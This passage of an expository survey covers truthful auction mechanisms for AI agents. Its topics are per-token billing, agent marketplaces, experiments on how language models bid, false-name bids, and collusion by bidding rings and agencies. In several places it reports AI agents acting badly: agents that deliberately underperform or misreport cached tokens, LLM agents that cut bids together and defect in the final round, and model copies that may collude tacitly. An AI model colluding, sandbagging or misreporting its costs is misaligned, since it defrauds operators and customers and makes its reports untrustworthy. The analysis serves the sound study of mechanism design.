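Even an agent that reports its cost and ability honestly may put in less effort once it has the job. Suppose X can spend 4 dollars instead of 6, which lowers its chance of success from 90% to 70%. If X receives a fixed payment of 9 dollars, it gains 2 dollars by spending less. If it instead earns 20 dollars more for success than for failure, spending less saves 2 dollars but reduces its average payment by 4, so it makes the full effort. Porter and colleagues mainly analyse failures that happen despite full effort, but they note that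 many of their results also hold when agents can fail on purpose.

Language model providers are rarely paid for results. They generally charge per token and count the tokens themselves. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so if a model produces "holiday" as one token, a dishonest provider could bill it as two, "holi" and "day", and the customer would see the same word.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that pricing per token gives providers an incentive to overcharge customers. If providers must reveal how the model generated the text, it is provably hard for them to find the most profitable false bill that does not look suspicious. But the paper presents a fast algorithm that finds false bills that still overcharge customers significantly without raising suspicion.

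It proposes charging per character. Customers can count characters themselves, and the total is the same however the provider splits the text. As with a bid in a second-price auction, the provider's report no longer affects its price, so it has no incentive to misreport tokens. The provider could still pad its answers or quietly use a cheaper model. Customers also can't check the character count if the provider bills for reasoning they never see.

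Billing also matters for IEMAS, which calculates agents' costs from token counts. The agents' own servers report how many tokens came from the cache, and cached tokens cost less. If a server reports no cached tokens although the conversation clearly continues an earlier one, IEMAS treats the cache as cleared. A dishonest agent could therefore charge full price for cached work, although it might lose some later requests because its costs appear higher.

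### Marketplaces for agents

*Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a full marketplace modelled on the exchanges that sell display ads. Groups of agents, called hubs, would bid to complete a user's task. In the paper's example, three hubs offer to arrange a business trip to Beijing and quote success rates between 85% and 95%. The exchange would score each offer on price, quality, time and risk, choose the best, and base the payment on the second-highest score plus a small increment. If there were too few bidders, it would assign the task directly at a price based on past transactions.

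The payment is meant to encourage truthful bids, but a second-price rule on scores has the same weakness as the first payment to Y. It can make hubs report prices honestly if the exchange measures everything else correctly, but it can't make them report a success rate honestly if nobody checks it. Yang and colleagues propose checking agents' abilities with benchmark tests, reviews by other agents and past results. For teams, they suggest the Shapley value, which divides the reward according to what each agent adds on average across all possible teams. The Shapley value is a rule for fair division and does not by itself make agents report honestly.

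The paper's simulation does not test any of this, because it assumes that agents report honestly. It builds profiles of ten existing software tools from keywords such as "file" or "analysis" in their descriptions. In a real market, an owner could improve a tool's profile by rewriting its description.

None of these papers identifies an open marketplace that uses truthful payments for agents' work in production. IEMAS ran on real model servers, but its questions came from public datasets instead of paying clients, and Gemp and colleagues supplied all the agents in their markets. Yang and colleagues describe Salesforce's AgentExchange, a commercial service with a similar name to their proposal, as a source of ready-made components that still relies on people to make decisions. A company could be using a truthful rule without having published it, but there is no public evidence yet of how such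 a rule performs when agents have different owners and real money is at stake.

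## Do learning algorithms and language models bid truthfully?

In a second-price auction, an honest bid is provably a best reply to anything the others do, but this does not guarantee that a bidder will find the honest bid and submit it. A program that learns from experience has to discover it from its own profits, while a language model has to recognise it from a description of the rules.

Bidders learn this slowly from experience because small errors cost very little. Suppose a bidder values an item at 25 dollars and faces two honest rivals whose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 49 dollars. If it bids honestly, it makes 2.17 dollars on average. If it bids 24, it makes about 1 cent less, because the two bids lead to different results in only 2 auctions out of 100. Even bidding 20 loses it only 23 cents on average.

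### People and the ascending clock

People often make mistakes in second-price auctions, usually by bidding too much. In laboratory auctions that John Kagel and Dan Levin reported in 1993, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below it. These figures come from *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which collects results from several such experiments. In a 2017 experiment by Shengwu Li, only about half of the bids followed the dominant strategy.

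Li explained why some truthful rules are harder to follow than others. He called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if it passes a stricter test than truthfulness: at any point where a participant could depart from the honest strategy, the worst outcome of keeping to it must be at least as good as the best outcome of departing (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026, *Engineering Simplicity*).

A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. Suppose a bidder values a GPU-hour at 5 dollars. The worst outcome of honestly bidding 5 is a profit of zero, while the best outcome of bidding 7 is to win the hour for free, a profit of 5 dollars. To see that 7 is the worse bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid, as in the table in the first section.

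An ascending clock auction passes the test. The price rises from zero, each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave, and the last one left pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. A bidder that values the item at 5 dollars gets zero if it leaves at 3 dollars, and at least zero if it stays until 5. Once the price reaches 5, staying longer cannot give it more than the zero it gets by leaving, so it can decide when to leave without thinking about its rivals.

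People bid more truthfully with a clock. Shah and colleagues measure error as the average gap between the actual bid and the bid that theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. They estimate errors of 9.3% for people in a sealed-bid second-price auction and 3.5% with the clock. They had to reconstruct these figures from published averages, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch found in 2022 that people also bid more truthfully in a sealed-bid auction if the instructions merely describe it as a clock auction. Li's test cannot explain this, because the rules and the available choices stay the same.

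### Programs that learn from profits

Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied repeated auctions between simple learning programs in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022). The programs use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each possible bid earns. A program usually submits the bid with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the estimate after each result. Although they were not programmed to collude, the programs settled on bids below the competitive level in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions.

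Suppose two programs both value an item at 10 dollars and bid in whole dollars, and one of them currently bids 2. In a first-price auction, the other's best reply is 3, which is still low. A program that experiments with this reply therefore raises the bids by only one step, and both programs can easily drift back down together. In a second-price auction, bids of 3 and 10 earn the same against a bid of 2, so a program may well jump to 10. Its rival can then no longer win at a low price, and bidding low stops being profitable.

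Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that bidding became more competitive when the auctioneer told each bidder the lowest bid that would have won, as Google did when it moved to first-price auctions. A program with this information can calculate what any other bid would have earned, so it quickly learns when a slightly higher bid would have been profitable.

Martin Bichler and colleagues later questioned how general the first-price result is. In their simulations, the result depended on Q-learning's settings and starting estimates, and it disappeared when a Q-learning program faced a different learning algorithm. Most other common algorithms ended up close to equilibrium. The use of bidding programs is therefore not enough reason to expect low bids, but a seller can reduce the risk by publishing the lowest winning bid.

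*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, reports similar behaviour in pricing, where first Q-learning programs and then language models arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. It notes that the standard theory of coalitions doesn't cover such cases, because the programs never communicate. Deliberate bidding rings are a separate problem, covered in the next section.

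### Lying to one's own agent

Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan consider a different kind of learner in *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2022). An agent's regret after T auctions is the profit it would have made with the best single bid, minus the profit it actually made:

R = max over b of Σ uₜ(b) − Σ uₜ(bₜ),

where uₜ(b) is what a bid of b would have earned in auction t, and bₜ is the agent's actual bid. A regret-minimising agent makes sure that R/T shrinks towards zero.

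Honest bidding leaves an agent with no regret in a second-price auction, but so do other strategies. An agent that always faces a rival it cannot profitably outbid earns nothing from any sensible bid, so it has no regret whether it bids its full value or half of it. It therefore stops learning before it has learned to bid honestly. The bids it is left with set the price the winner pays, so the winner's owner has a reason to influence them.

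A small example shows how. Suppose a lab values a GPU-hour at 4 dollars and a start-up values it at 3. The lab's agent can bid 1 or 3, and the start-up's agent can bid 0 or 2. The higher bid is a dominant strategy for each. Both agents start with even odds and use multiplicative weights, a standard regret-minimising method that makes each bid's odds proportional to

exp(step size × what the bid would have earned so far).

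The lab's agent soon learns to bid 3 nearly every time. From then on, the start-up's agent earns nothing from either bid, and its odds stop moving. With very small steps, it ends up bidding 2 with probability

1 − 2^−(1 + c/a),

where c = 2 is the start-up's profit from winning at a price of 1, and a is the profit that the lab's agent believes it makes at a price of 2. The lab controls a, because it tells its agent what the hour is worth.

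| Value the lab gives its agent | Start-up's agent bids 2 | Average price | Lab's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 75% | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 65% | 1.29 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 58% | 1.16 | 2.84 |

An inflated value makes the lab's agent switch to the high bid sooner, which leaves the start-up's agent less time to learn that its own high bid can win. The lab gains by giving its own software a false value, even though the auction is truthful and both agents learn competently. Doing this in a real auction carries some risk, since the lab would overpay if a rival bid 8 dollars.

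Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in second-price auctions between regret-minimising agents, owners have incentives to misreport their values to their own agents. In first-price auctions, they find that reporting the true value to one's agent is a dominant strategy. The agents learn to bid so that the owner who reported the higher value wins at a price near the lower reported value. For the owners, who only choose what to report, this works like a second-price auction.

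This reverses the usual advice about which auction format is safe for honest bidders, but only for owners who let this kind of algorithm choose their bids. These owners want only profit, unlike the advertisers with cost targets in the section on autobidding. An owner who knows the second-price proof can avoid the problem by fixing the agent's bid at the true value.

### Language models in textbook auctions

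Language models do not need thousands of auctions to learn the second-price rule, because their training data probably includes textbooks that explain it. Shah and colleagues tested five models in seven auction formats, with three bidders running on the same model in each auction. They told each bidder the rules and gave it one chance to make a profit. In five formats, they also told each bidder exactly what the item was worth to it. In three of those five, the bidders' values shared a common component, but bidding truthfully was still the best strategy because all three formats used the second-price rule, with either sealed bids or a clock.

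The table shows the average error, with the number of bids in brackets. In the first-price auction, the recommended bid is two-thirds of the value.

| Bidder (model version) | Second-price | First-price | Second-price, related values | Clock, related values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, reconstructed | 5.6% | 24.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.7% (270) | 27.6% (285) | 10.7% (291) | 0.8% (106) |
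| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 9.7% (90) | 24.1% (90) | 9.6% (90) | 5.7% (46) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 3.0% (87) | 27.1% (90) | 8.0% (87) | Too few bids |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 0.2% (87) | 0.1% (87) | 1.4% (87) | No bids |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 54.9% (90) | 38.2% (90) | 53.1% (90) | Too few bids |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini bid better in the second-price auction than in the first-price one, as people do. People tend to bid too high in second-price auctions, but the models often bid too low. Among bids that missed the value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low, while about two-thirds of Claude's were too high.

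GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before it answers, bid almost perfectly in every sealed-bid auction where it knew its value. It recorded no bids in the clock auctions because it stated the dominant strategy outright instead of answering step by step.

GPT-5-mini did much worse when it had to estimate the item's value. In two of the formats, the item was worth the same to everyone, and each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of that value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win and to have overestimated, which economists call the winner's curse. The model's error was 15% under the second-price rule and 30% under the first-price rule, with 30 bids in each. The truthfulness proofs assume that bidders know their own values, so they don't apply to these formats, and knowing the honest strategy helps a model little.

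Albayaydh and Zhao ran a smaller test in August 2026, reported in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* Three bidders competed for one item, so the auction, which they call VCG, was an ordinary second-price auction. In 30 auctions per model, the bidder with the highest value, 90, always won. Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, bid 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, bid 90 only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

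The mechanism's guarantee held for both models, because no other bid would have earned Llama 3.1 more than a bid of 90. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that it held for only one of them, but the difference was in how the models behaved. The errors were also harmless in this set-up because the runner-up valued the item at only 65. If the runner-up bid honestly, a bid of 75 still won and the winner still paid 65. Against a rival bidding 85, the same bids would sometimes have lost an item that was worth buying at that price.

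### First-price habits

Zhu and colleagues examined why models underbid. In September 2026 they reported tests of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, a model from 2025 that anyone can download. They deliberately chose models that still make mistakes. Three bidders had values between 0 and 49 dollars, and each wrote a short plan before bidding. The table shows the average bid minus value, in dollars.

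| Model | Sealed second-price bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The models' most common plan was to bid a little below value to leave room for profit. This makes sense in a first-price auction, but the models also did it under rules where it doesn't. GPT-4o bid a similar share of its value under all three rules, averaging 82% in first-price auctions and 88% in both second-price and third-price auctions. With three bidders, the theoretical bids are 67%, 100% and 200% of value, respectively.

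The models generally bid as they had planned. When a plan specified an amount, the bid matched it almost exactly, so the mistake was in the plan rather than in the arithmetic that followed.

A clock auction corrects the habit because bidders never have to name a number. It is also expensive to run with a language model, because the model must answer a question at each price. If the price rises in steps of 50 cents, a model that values the item at 49 dollars may have to answer nearly a hundred questions instead of one.

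A simpler remedy is to explain the rule better. Zhu and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt, including "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." The average size of the error fell from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars. Making the same point by describing what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to 1.29 dollars. Both improvements appeared in all four models, but they are no longer significant at the 5% level after correcting for all 20 prompts in the study.

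Other advice was useless or harmful. Models told to consider the worst case for each bid mentioned worst cases in many more of their plans, but their bids hardly changed. Telling models to think about what their rivals would bid raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. That advice suits a first-price auction, but a bidder in a second-price auction can safely ignore rivals' bids.

In tests by Shah and colleagues, describing the sealed-bid auction as a clock auction reduced error for two models and increased it for a third. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%. Claude's fell only from 8.1% to 7.1%, and the share of its bids within 2% of its value dropped from 28% to 7%. Gemini's error rose from 5.0% to 9.3%.

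A model's explanation does not reliably show whether advice has worked. Models bid better after reading that their bid does not set the price they pay, but none of their 600 plans repeated this point. An owner can better check whether an agent bids honestly by giving it test auctions with known values and looking at its bids.

### Newer models

Zhu and colleagues also tested four more capable models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that better prompts have little room to help models that already bid close to honestly. A separate language model judged that 45% of the newer models' plans explained why honest bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% of the older models' plans. In 198 plans, GPT-5 mentioned bidding below its value but rejected the idea, and each of these plans led to a bid within 50 cents of the value.

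Together with GPT-5-mini's results, this suggests that mostly older and smaller models underbid in a plain second-price auction. The problem persists because developers still use small models where cost matters, as in the agent markets of the previous section.

But these auctions are an easy test, because each sold a single item under textbook rules, and a model could do well by recognising the auction's name. A VCG auction for bundles of GPUs is truthful for the same reason as a second-price auction, but its payments are harder to follow, and a model might bid slightly below its true value instead. A better test would describe an unfamiliar truthful rule without naming it, alongside a similar rule that is not truthful, and check whether the model bids differently under the two.

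### When the best bid depends on the others

Without a truthful rule, an owner has to tell an agent how to think about its rivals, and small differences in the instructions may affect its bids. For example, one bidding prompt in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) includes a reminder that lower bids lead to lower payments, while another includes a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Both reminders are true in a first-price auction, though they push bids in opposite directions, and the first is false in a second-price auction.

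In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (April 2026) used Google's Gemini Pro to test the Kelly mechanism, which divides capacity among users in proportion to what they pay. The paper cites the February documentation for Gemini version 3.1. Two agents each valued the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium, each pays 0.50 for half of it and makes a profit of 0.50.

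When the prompt told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, they moved to this equilibrium. Another prompt covered ten rounds and explained that the agents could get the same shares for less money if they all cut their bids by the same factor. It also advised them to signal with a low bid, match a rival that bid low, and punish one that took advantage. The agents then cut their bids together. In one run, the first agent's bid fell to 0.10 and the second's to 0.20.

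If both pay 0.10, each makes 0.90. Either could earn 1.21 in a single round by raising its bid to about 0.35, so the arrangement depends on the threat of later punishment. Consistent with this, in the paper's other game, in which firms choose how much to produce, one agent stopped cooperating in the last round, when nobody could punish it any more.

Yao and colleagues present this as a tendency to cooperate, but in the Kelly test the prompt had supplied both the idea and the strategy. They show only three runs, and with more than two agents the cooperation broke down when each could see only the total of the bids. They also count the result as a gain in social welfare, because they add up the agents' profits after payments. When both agents pay 0.10, each still gets a half share, so the total value does not change, and the agents together gain the 0.80 that the operator loses.

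The experiment shows how much a bid can depend on the prompt when the best bid depends on what others do. Two owners with the same model and the same values could get very different results because one of them wrote "this round only" in the prompt.

### Preferences that change with the prompt

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from May (Guo, 2026), makes the stronger claim that VCG itself fails to guarantee truthful bidding by language-model agents. The same model can prefer one outcome under one prompt and the opposite under another. Guo argues that, as a result, every VCG mechanism has some assignment of prompts under which an agent gains by lying.

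In the construction, an agent's current prompt makes it prefer outcome a to outcome a′. An honest report leads to a, but the agent instead reports the values it would have had under another prompt, which leads to a′. According to the thesis, this misreport can leave the agent better off.

Suppose several users of a cluster must choose a day for maintenance. Under its current prompt, the agent values Monday at 6 and Tuesday at 4. Under the other prompt, it would value Monday at 2 and Tuesday at 8. The other users together value Monday at 7 and Tuesday at 4.

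| Agent reports | Day chosen | Usual VCG charge | Agent's utility | Charge in Guo's proof | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 (true) | Monday | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 and 8 | Tuesday | 3 | 1 | −3 | 7 |

The agent's lie moves maintenance to Tuesday, which leaves the others worse off by 3. VCG charges the agent 3 for this harm, so lying reduces its utility from 6 to 1. In the thesis's proof, the payment has the opposite sign, so the agent receives 3 for the harm it causes and lying appears to benefit it.

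The same holds in general. Let D be the amount by which the agent prefers a to a′, and α the amount by which the others together prefer a to a′. With the thesis's payment, the lie gains α − D, which is positive when α exceeds D. With the usual charge, the lie loses D + α. This loss cannot be negative, because it equals the total value of a minus that of a′, and the mechanism chose a as the better outcome.

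The second prompt also adds nothing to the argument. It only suggests a false report, and the VCG proof already covers every false report, wherever it comes from. If the construction were valid, it would show that VCG fails for people and firms too.

A weaker version of the worry remains when an agent acts for a user, as it usually does. The user has a value for each outcome whatever the prompt says. If we treat the user as the participant, the theorem holds again and the best report is the user's true value, but the theorem doesn't ensure that the agent will submit it. In the example, if the user values the days at 6 and 4 but the agent is using the wrong prompt and reports 2 and 8, the user ends up with 1 instead of 6. The user then has a good reason to fix the prompt, but first has to notice the mistake.

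Prompts can distort bids even when they state the bidder's value correctly. When Zhu and colleagues told bidders to act as if they disliked risk, the average error rose from $3.20 to $4.71, with increases in all four models. The instruction should make no difference in a second-price auction, where bidding truthfully is best in every case.

If an agent has no user with a settled value and its preferences depend entirely on the prompt, it still does best under any one prompt to report the values it has at that moment, as long as they don't change before the outcome. But no outcome has a single value to the agent across prompts, so nobody can say which outcome has the highest total value.

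The thesis's own figures suggest that prompts rarely reverse preferences. Guo estimates the rate at 1.5% to 3.1% on a set of strategic games for four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Ordinary mistakes were far more common, at 11% to 19%.

Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms for such agents, which present a series of simple offers to accept or refuse. The clock experiments support this advice for agents that know their value but struggle with the rule. These mechanisms do not help an agent that has the wrong value. If a prompt leads an agent to value a GPU-hour at 8 dollars when its user values it at 5, the agent will stay in a clock auction until the price reaches 8.

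### Bidders who cannot state their costs

Some participants cannot report their costs truthfully because they don't know them. A household may be unable to put a price on running the washing machine at night, but it can say whether it would rather do that or turn down the heating. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) replaces the report with a series of such comparisons. A planner estimates each participant's costs from its answers, then chooses the outcome with the lowest total estimated cost and makes VCG payments based on the estimates.

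Answers can be inconsistent, so the method treats them as partly random. The probability that a participant prefers option a to option b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(cost of b − cost of a))).

If turning down the heating costs a household 1 dollar and washing at night costs it 2 dollars, it turns down the heating 73% of the time. If both cost the same, it picks each half the time. The planner therefore learns the size of the cost difference from how often the household picks each option.

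The paper assumes that each participant's cost is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the number of kilowatt-hours moved to the night. The planner has to ask each participant more than d(d + 1)/2 questions, which means at least 16 for five features, and it chooses the questions that reveal most about the weights. After K questions, the most a participant can gain by answering dishonestly is, with high probability, of the order of

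d / √K,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The mechanism is therefore only approximately truthful, and halving the possible gain takes about four times as many questions. An honest participant may also make a small loss, within the same limit.

The usual VCG argument still applies because the planner learns each participant's costs separately, so a participant's answers cannot change the estimates for the others. If the planner pooled the answers of similar households to ask fewer questions, a household's answers could change the estimates for the others, and through them its own payment.

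*Knightian Auctions*, mentioned in the first section, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about bidders who know their values only roughly. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what a bidder knows. Landolt and colleagues assume that a participant has an exact cost that guides its answers, and that the randomness in those answers averages out over many questions. Asking more questions will not help if the participant has no exact cost or if its answers consistently err in one direction.

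The paper supports its theory with a simulation of a local electricity market that involved no real households. The method might also suit agents that bid for tasks, because language models predict their own costs poorly. An agent would only have to say which of two jobs would cost it more, rather than put a price on either. But it would have to be right more often than chance and give the same answers when someone rewrites its prompt.

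## How can bidders or the auctioneer cheat in a truthful auction?

Even in a truthful auction, bidders may agree on their bids in advance, and one bidder may pose as several. The auctioneer may also break its own rules, which is easy when only the auctioneer sees the bids.

### Two losers who become winners

Suppose two GPUs are for sale by VCG auction. A values the pair at 10 dollars and has no use for a single GPU, while B and C want one each and value it at 2. If everyone bids honestly, A wins and pays 4, the value that B and C lose. But if B and C agree to bid 10 each, their bids total 20 and they win. Going by the bids, the other bidders would get at most 10 in value without B, and they still get 10 when B takes part, all of it C's. B therefore appears to cause no loss and pays nothing, and neither does C, for the same reason.

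| Bids by B and C | Winner | Payments | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 (honest) | A | A pays 4 | 10 |
| 10 and 2 | B and C | B pays 8, C pays 0 | 4 |
| 10 and 10 | B and C | None | 4 |

The seller gets nothing, although A offered 10 dollars, and welfare falls from 10 to 4.

This doesn't contradict the proof of truthfulness because, as the middle row shows, B loses money if it lies alone, paying 8 dollars for a GPU it values at 2. Each bidder gains from lying only because the other's lie lowers its payment, so B has to trust C. If C backs out and bids 2, C still gets a free GPU and only B loses money. A single owner who enters both bids under two names avoids this risk.

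The scheme can also fail if someone else wants a single GPU. Suppose D values one at 8 dollars and bids honestly. B and C still win with bids of 10 dollars, but each now pays 8 because it displaces D.

### One bidder, several names

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) defines a false-name bid as one made under a fictitious name, and a false-name-proof auction as one where each bidder does best to report its true valuation under a single name, whatever the others do. VCG is not false-name-proof, even when the goods go to the bidder who values them most. In the paper's example, one bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival values only the pair, at 12. Under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12. If it enters two names that each bid 7 for a different good, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, so the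 bidder gets both goods for 10.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for bundles of goods is both false-name-proof and always efficient, so a different payment rule cannot fix this without giving up efficiency. The proof works with any suitable numbers, such as these.

Suppose a rival values a pair of GPUs at 12 dollars, and two small bidders value one GPU each at 10. An efficient auction must give each small bidder a GPU. Either of them would still have won with any bid above 2, so a truthful auction can charge each at most 2, or 4 in total.

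If a single lab that values each GPU at 10 and the pair at 20 replaces the small bidders, it should win both GPUs. The lab could pose as the two small bidders and pay at most 4, so a false-name-proof auction cannot charge it more than 4 when it bids under its own name.

Although this auction removes the reason to use false names, it creates a reason to lie about values. Suppose the lab values each GPU at only 3 dollars, or 6 for the pair, so the rival should now win. If the lab claims to value the pair at 20, it wins both GPUs for at most 4 dollars and gains at least 2.

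VCG is safe from false names in some settings. Yokoo and colleagues show that it is safe if, for all the valuations that bidders might report, each additional bidder adds less to the total value the more bidders are already there. The first example breaks this condition because a bid of 10 for one GPU adds nothing to the total when A is the only other bidder, but adds 10 when there is already another such bid.

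The condition holds if every bidder treats the goods as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never makes a bidder want less of another. This is true of a lab that wants several identical GPUs and values each additional one no more than the last. It is not true of a lab whose training run needs two GPUs and can't use one alone, because if one becomes too expensive, the lab no longer wants the other.

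### Why VCG is rare for bundles

In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom trace several of VCG's weaknesses to the same condition, which is that some bidders don't treat the items as substitutes. In their main example, a government sells two radio spectrum licences. One company wants only the pair and will pay 2 billion dollars for it, while two others will each pay 2 billion for a single licence. The two single-licence bidders win and pay nothing, even though all three companies bid honestly. If either of those two had stayed away, the government would have received 2 billion.

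The government and the losing company could both gain by making a deal with each other. Ausubel and Milgrom consider revenue unacceptably low whenever a group that includes the seller could gain this way. If the first company had been willing to pay 1 billion for each licence separately, the government would have received 2 billion from the two winners, and no such deal would have been possible.

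They also prove that if the auctioneer cannot rule out bidders who add up the values of separate goods, VCG is sure to be safe from false names and from collusion among losers only if every bidder treats the goods as substitutes. Whether an extra bidder can reduce revenue depends on the same condition. This is a problem for anyone selling computing capacity, because jobs that need several machines together violate the condition, and those jobs are the main reason to accept bids for bundles.

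VCG can also discourage useful mergers. If the two winning licence bidders merged, they would pay 2 billion instead of nothing, so they would be worse off even if the merger created 1 billion of new value. Even if a seller prevents bidders from using false names, then, firms that would work better together still have a reason to stay separate.

Budget limits can also make a bidder's best bid depend on what others bid. Suppose a lab values one GPU at 10 dollars and two at 20 but cannot bid more than 12 for any bundle. Bidder B wants one GPU and bids 8. If nobody else bids, even a bid of 12 for the pair wins both GPUs only if the lab bids less than 4 for one. If bidder C bids 11 for one GPU, the lab must bid more than 8 for one GPU to win anything. In either case the lab would pay 8 dollars, which is well within its budget.

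Bidders may also hesitate to reveal their true values because others could use the information against them later. Ausubel and Milgrom note that the public was angry when buyers of government assets paid far less than the maximum they had announced. For identical goods with falling marginal values, they recommend Ausubel's ascending auction, which leads to the same outcome as Vickrey's rule but never requires winners to reveal how much more they would have paid.

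### Bidding rings in simple auctions

Likely winners can collude even when only one item is for sale. Suppose A values a GPU at 10 dollars, B values it at 9 and C at 3. If all three bid honestly in a second-price auction, A wins and pays 9. If B agrees to stay out, A pays 3 and can share the saving with B.

The second-price rule makes this agreement easier for A and B to keep. A still bids 10, so if B breaks its promise, B can win only by paying at least 10 for something it values at 9. In a first-price auction, A would have to bid just above 3 to benefit from the agreement, and B could then outbid A and make almost 6 dollars.

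An auction that is safe from false-name bids can still be vulnerable to collusion. Yokoo and colleagues give an example with two goods and two bidders who treat them as substitutes. Each bidder values its favourite good at 10, the other at 9 and the pair at 18. If both bid truthfully, each wins its favourite and pays 8. If both claim to have no use for the other's favourite, they win the same goods and pay nothing.

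### Agencies that bid for competitors

Many advertisers let a marketing agency bid for them, and one agency may represent several advertisers in the same auction. In *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020) show how such an agency can lower prices even if none of its clients asks it to collude.

In the example from the section on advertising, the airline, hotel and surf school value a click at 10, 4 and 2 dollars, and the two ad positions get 200 and 100 clicks an hour. Suppose one agency bids for both the airline and the surf school. The surf school doesn't win a position anyway, so the agency loses nothing by setting the surf school's bid to zero.

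| Situation | Airline pays | Hotel pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared agency, VCG or GSP | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Shared agency, VCG | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Shared agency, GSP, at first | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Shared agency, GSP, after the hotel reacts | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Under VCG, the airline immediately pays less because it no longer has to compensate for keeping the surf school off the page. The hotel, which has no connection to the agency, also saves 200 dollars and keeps bidding its true value.

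Under GSP, the surf school's bid sets only the hotel's price, so at first the agency gains nothing. But the hotel now makes 400 dollars an hour in the lower position, and it would make as much in the top position only if it paid 2 dollars a click. The hotel therefore lowers its bid from 3 dollars to 2, which reduces the airline's payment.

Decarolis and colleagues prove that VCG and GSP lose the same revenue if the agency's bids have to look like those of independent advertisers. Without this restriction, GSP can lose more. The agency can then also profit from letting ads appear in the wrong order under GSP. Under VCG the order stays efficient, because each client has to do at least as well as it would by leaving the agency. In an example with five advertisers, an agency that represents the first and third lowers VCG revenue from 96 to 86. The model assumes that all bidders know each other's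 values.

The paper also finds that competition between agencies may not help. An agency's own bids affect what its clients pay, as in a first-price auction, so two rival agencies might never settle on stable bids. Individual advertisers had the same problem in Overture's early auctions.

Evidence of such coordination comes from GSP auctions. Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023), in *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, examined data from late 2010 and early 2011 on 71 popular keywords on a major search engine. For each keyword, a single agency represented exactly two of the advertisers. The researchers tested whether repeated bids on a keyword fitted competition or coordination better, and detected coordination in 55% of the keywords.

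The value of a click to the agency's clients could not be observed, but an upper limit could be calculated. Based on that limit, the search engine lost at most 5.3% to 10.4% of competitive revenue. About three-quarters of the loss came from independent advertisers lowering their own bids in response, as the hotel does. The sample is old and the search engine chose the keywords, so the figures are weak evidence of how common coordination is today.

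*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2021) uses data from nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions to estimate that the average rise in concentration from mergers and acquisitions among agencies reduced the platform's revenue by about 11%. This estimate reflects agencies' buying power in general rather than particular agreements on bids. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, it also does not account for what platforms might do to win the money back, such as offering their own bidding software. Decarolis warns in the summary that such responses could entrench the platforms' monopoly power.

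Not all of this is cheating. According to the 2023 paper, American and European competition law generally allows an agency to coordinate its clients' bids, because the agency is an independent firm acting on its own initiative. The coordination may not be allowed if competing advertisers hire the same agency in order to collude.

### Cheap names and copied models

Yokoo and colleagues worried that a bidder could use several email addresses to bid under false names. AI agents make such names easier to create, because a company that runs one agent can also run a hundred copies under separate accounts. The false names are also harder to recognise, because the company can give each copy its own bidding history and writing style.

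Copies can also make a marketplace look more competitive than it is. The market for unfinished work by Chang and colleagues, described in the section on tasks, relies on two identical agents bidding against each other to raise the price to the work's full value. An owner who controlled both copies would tell one of them to bid nothing to keep the price down.

When different owners use copies of the same model, each copy bids in its own owner's interest. But if the model's provider also manages their bids, it can coordinate them like a marketing agency. Even without a common manager, the copies might reason alike. In the example with two GPUs, B cannot do better than bid 10 if it expects C to bid 10, and vice versa. Two copies that expect each other to reason this way could make the same bids as a ring without communicating, though learning programs have so far shown such tacit coordination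 mainly in simpler settings.

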